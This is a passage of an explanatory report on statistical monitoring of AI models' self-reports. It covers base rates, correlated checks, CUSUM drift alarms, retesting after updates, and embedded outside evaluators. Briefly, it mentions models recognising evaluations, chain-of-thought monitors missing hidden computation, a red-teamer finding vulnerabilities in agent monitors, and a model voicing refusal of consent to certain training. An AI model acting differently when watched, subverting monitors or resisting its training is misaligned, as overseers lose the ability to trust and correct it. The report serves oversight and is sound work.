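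Counting alarms doesn't reliably show how common a fault is either. A customer who knows both rates can estimate the base rate as (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*), which gives the correct 0.1 per cent in the example. But if the true false-alarm rate were 5.1 per cent and the customer assumed 5, the estimate would be 233 faulty conversations per 100,000, when the actual number is 100.

### Adding a second check

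A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the customer reviews only conversations that both checks flag. It also flags 64 of the 80 true alarms and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. About 20 per cent of the remaining alarms are real, and reviewing them takes about 52 hours, but the customer misses 36 faults instead of 20.

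Each alarm from an independent check multiplies the odds of a fault by *h* ÷ *f*, which is 16 here. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become 16 to 999 after one alarm and 256 to 999 after two.

Checks that read the same text are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a user wrongly accuses the model of ignoring a request, and the model apologises. When the model rereads the conversation, it may report that it broke an instruction, and an outside reader may conclude the same from the apology. If the second check confirms 60 per cent of the first check's false alarms and 95 per cent of its true ones, 2,997 false and 76 true alarms remain. Only 2.5 per cent of the remaining alarms are real, even though each check on its own is as accurate as before.

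The self-report could still be independent evidence if it drew on something that isn't in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* doesn't count an answer as introspection if the model only infers it from its earlier outputs. A customer who combines such an answer with an outside reader's judgment is counting much of the same evidence twice.

A better second check uses other evidence. For a programming task, it could compare the command log with the model's account or run tests the model has never seen. For a factual answer, it could look up the source. Even these checks can share mistakes with the self-report, for example if an ambiguous instruction misleads both the model and whoever wrote the tests.

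Customers can measure how often both checks wrongly flag the same conversation. Among 2,000 conversations known to be good, the first check should flag about 100. If the second check is independent of the first, it should flag about five of those 100. If it flags 60, the checks aren't independent and the 20 per cent figure doesn't apply.

### Human review and missed faults

Reviewers should first judge the conversation and logs without seeing the self-report, because a fluent admission could persuade them that a fault occurred. They can then read the self-report for clues about where to look. Some of their cases should be unflagged, so that they can't assume a conversation is suspicious because it reached them.

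A customer who reviews only the alarms learns nothing about the faults that the monitor missed. In the example with one check, 20 of the 94,925 unflagged conversations are faulty. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have about a 19 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. The customer therefore can't measure the hit rate from ordinary use and has to keep adding prepared conversations with known faults. If the true hit rate is 80 per cent, an estimate from 100 prepared conversations has a standard error of four percentage points.

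Prepared cases may overstate how well the monitor works if the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model mentioned being evaluated much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. A customer can make recognition harder by replaying real conversations that contained a confirmed fault, with the names and details changed.

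For each reading, the customer should record the exact question, the model version and settings, the system prompt, the turn, and the answer with any token probabilities. The record should also include the reviewer's verdict and enough of the conversation to replay it again. These records may contain confidential material, so they need the same protection as the original conversations.

A provider should also be careful about training on such records, because that could teach the model which answers reviewers like. According to *Model Welfare Assessment*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model said it would not consent to training on data describing its own self-reports. That statement is itself a self-report, but such training could make later self-reports less reliable whatever the model prefers.

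### Detecting a gradual change

A monitor can also look for changes in the average, which may reveal a problem too small to stand out in any one conversation. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect small lasting changes in a production process. Each day, the customer calculates

*z* = (day's average − baseline average) ÷ standard deviation of the daily averages in the baseline

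*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 4. When nothing has changed, *z* averages 0, so subtracting 0.5 tends to pull *S* back to 0. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, *S* grows by about 0.5 a day and takes about eight days to reach 4. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that subtracting half the size of the shift gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms.

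In the invented example below, the model rates how likely it is to have broken an instruction on a scale from 0 to 9. The baseline average is 1.20, and the standard deviation of the daily averages is 0.05.

| Day | Average rating | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
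| 7 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

The alarm goes off on day 8, even though every day's average is within two standard deviations of the baseline. The change probably began just after *S* was last at 0, which here means day 1. The customer can then look for an event on that date, such as a new system prompt.

Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of days until an alarm. It can be written as

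days ≈ (e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) ÷ 2*d*²

where *d* is the shift in standard deviations minus 0.5, and *b* is the alarm limit plus 1.166. For a shift of one standard deviation, *d* is 0.5 and the result is 8.3 days. With no shift, *d* is −0.5 and the result is about 338 days between false alarms. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, reads similar values for a limit of 4 off a printed chart: 8 readings to detection and 370 between false alarms.

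A customer should usually watch for falls as well as rises. A sudden drop in admissions might mean that the model behaves better, or that an update has made it admit less. Adding a second sum to detect falls halves the time between false alarms to about 169 days. A customer running 30 two-sided monitors for different tasks and questions should expect a false alarm about every six days.

An ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm only when one reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, is much slower than a CUSUM to detect small shifts. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares it with a two-sided CUSUM that has a limit of 5. The ordinary chart takes 43.9 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes 10.4 and has fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart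 is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6, so many users run both.

### When the drift alarm misleads

These false-alarm rates hold if each day's average is independent of the previous day's, which is unlikely for a chatbot whose users return with the same problems. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 days gives one every 38 days if each day's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's average from earlier days and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

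A short baseline also causes false alarms. After 16 days, the standard error of the baseline average is a quarter of the daily standard deviation. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the expected time to a false alarm falls from Bourazas's 200 days to about 56.

Noisier readings can set off the alarm even if the average stays the same. In another of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation cuts the 200 days to about 15. A customer who switches from expected ratings to sampled digits therefore needs a new baseline, even though the model hasn't changed.

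The CUSUM measures a shift in standard deviations, which doesn't show whether the shift is large enough to matter to the customer. If ratings vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 400 conversations has a standard error of 0.05. With 40,000 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.005, and a lasting shift of less than a hundredth of a point could trigger an alarm if nothing else varied from day to day. Customers should decide in advance how large a change they would act on, and subtract half of that change each day.

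A fixed set of stored conversations helps to locate the cause of a change in ratings. If the customer replays the same 200 conversations every day and the ratings for them change, then the model, the API or the measurement has changed. If those ratings stay the same while ratings from live conversations rise, the users or their tasks have probably changed. The follow-up questions that Sam and colleagues used to detect substituted models could also be asked daily to check for an unannounced update.

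### Retesting after every update

A new model version can interpret the same question differently. Anthropic asks its models how likely they are to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right. According to the blog thezvi, Opus 5's answer was 41 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic attributes the increase to Opus 5's view that it could deserve moral consideration even without being conscious. If that is right, the newer model applies a different standard for moral status, and a monitor that compared the two figures would have wrongly reported a change in the model's condition.

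Training can also affect the answers directly. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, and says that Anthropic is investigating. The cause is uncertain, but if he is right, higher ratings from that model would not show that its welfare had improved.

After an update, the customer should:

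1. Stop comparing new readings with the old baseline.
2. Replay the stored conversations on both versions, if the old one is still available, to see how far the ratings have moved.
3. Repeat the validity tests on the new version, including the sham cases and the outside reader.
4. Collect a new baseline and set a new alarm limit.

Until the new version passes, the customer should not use its self-reports to choose which conversations to review. In the meantime, the customer can rely on logs and outside readers, or keep using the old version if the provider allows it.

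After a repair, the CUSUM can restart at half the alarm limit instead of at 0, so that it raises an alarm sooner if the repair didn't work. In the textbook chapter's example, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but false alarms come every 430 readings on average instead of every 465.

### Who can monitor what

A company that builds a product on someone else's model (a deployer) has the conversations but not the model's internals. An outside evaluator with an ordinary API account has neither. The provider has both but also has a commercial interest in the results.

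| | Deployer | Outside evaluator with an API | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Its own users' | Only those it creates | Those its data rules let it read |
| Logs of actions | For its own product | For its own tests | For actions on its own systems |
| Raw reasoning | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Probes and steering | No | No | Yes |
| Most suitable task | Daily monitoring of its own product | Testing questions and comparing models | Checking self-reports against internals |

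A deployer is in the best position to run the daily monitor because it knows what its product should do and can see when something went wrong. However, a small company may not have enough confirmed faults to measure a hit rate. Several deployers could pool graded cases, though confidential conversations would make this difficult.

An outside evaluator can test the same questions on models from many providers and publish the results, including how they change after updates. It can't find out how often faults occur in real use, because it chooses its own test conversations. It would have to get those base rates from deployers or providers.

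A provider could ask the question in a copy of a real conversation and read a probe at the same time. If the ratings and probe readings began to diverge after an update, the provider would know to retest the question and could warn customers before they relied on the new ratings.

### What providers do now

Anthropic already asks each new model for ratings. Its report on Opus 5 says that the model's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews was among the highest and most consistent of any model Anthropic had evaluated. A month earlier, Anthropic had given Sonnet 5 a shorter welfare assessment that also covered sentiment. These interviews test a model periodically and don't monitor customers' conversations. Training a model to give a standard answer would also produce high, consistent ratings.

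Anthropic assesses the mood that a model appears to show in training and real use. According to *Model Welfare Assessment*, Anthropic used other language models as judges for Mythos Preview. They rated 75.4 per cent of training material as neutral, 18.4 per cent as mildly positive, 3.6 per cent as mildly negative and 0.1 per cent as strongly negative. They rated between 88 and 96 per cent of the material from real use as neutral, and negative mood appeared almost only when the model failed at a task and the user criticised it. In a validity test, these judges would count as outside readers, so the part of Anthropic's practice that most resembles continuous mood monitoring doesn't depend on asking the model.

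Providers also monitor reasoning that customers can't see. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring alongside confessions as one layer of its safety measures. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* warns that both methods depend on the model's internal computation showing up in what it writes. If an important part of the computation never does, both checks can fail together.

Outsiders have had some chance to test providers' monitoring. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

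### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside experts work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, these embedded evaluators can observe training and speak with staff. The arrangement is voluntary. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to choosing firms that do other significant business with the labs they assess.

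By mid-October, six METR employees had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

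METR still can't access customer data or the model's architecture. It therefore can't run a self-report monitor on customers' conversations, and it may have trouble building its own probes without knowing the architecture. Even employee-like access doesn't include a stream of real conversations, which an ordinary deployer gets from its own product.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. They get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

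Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The claims it will assess include that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. An outside evaluator with that kind of access could also run steering tests of self-reports on a closed model.
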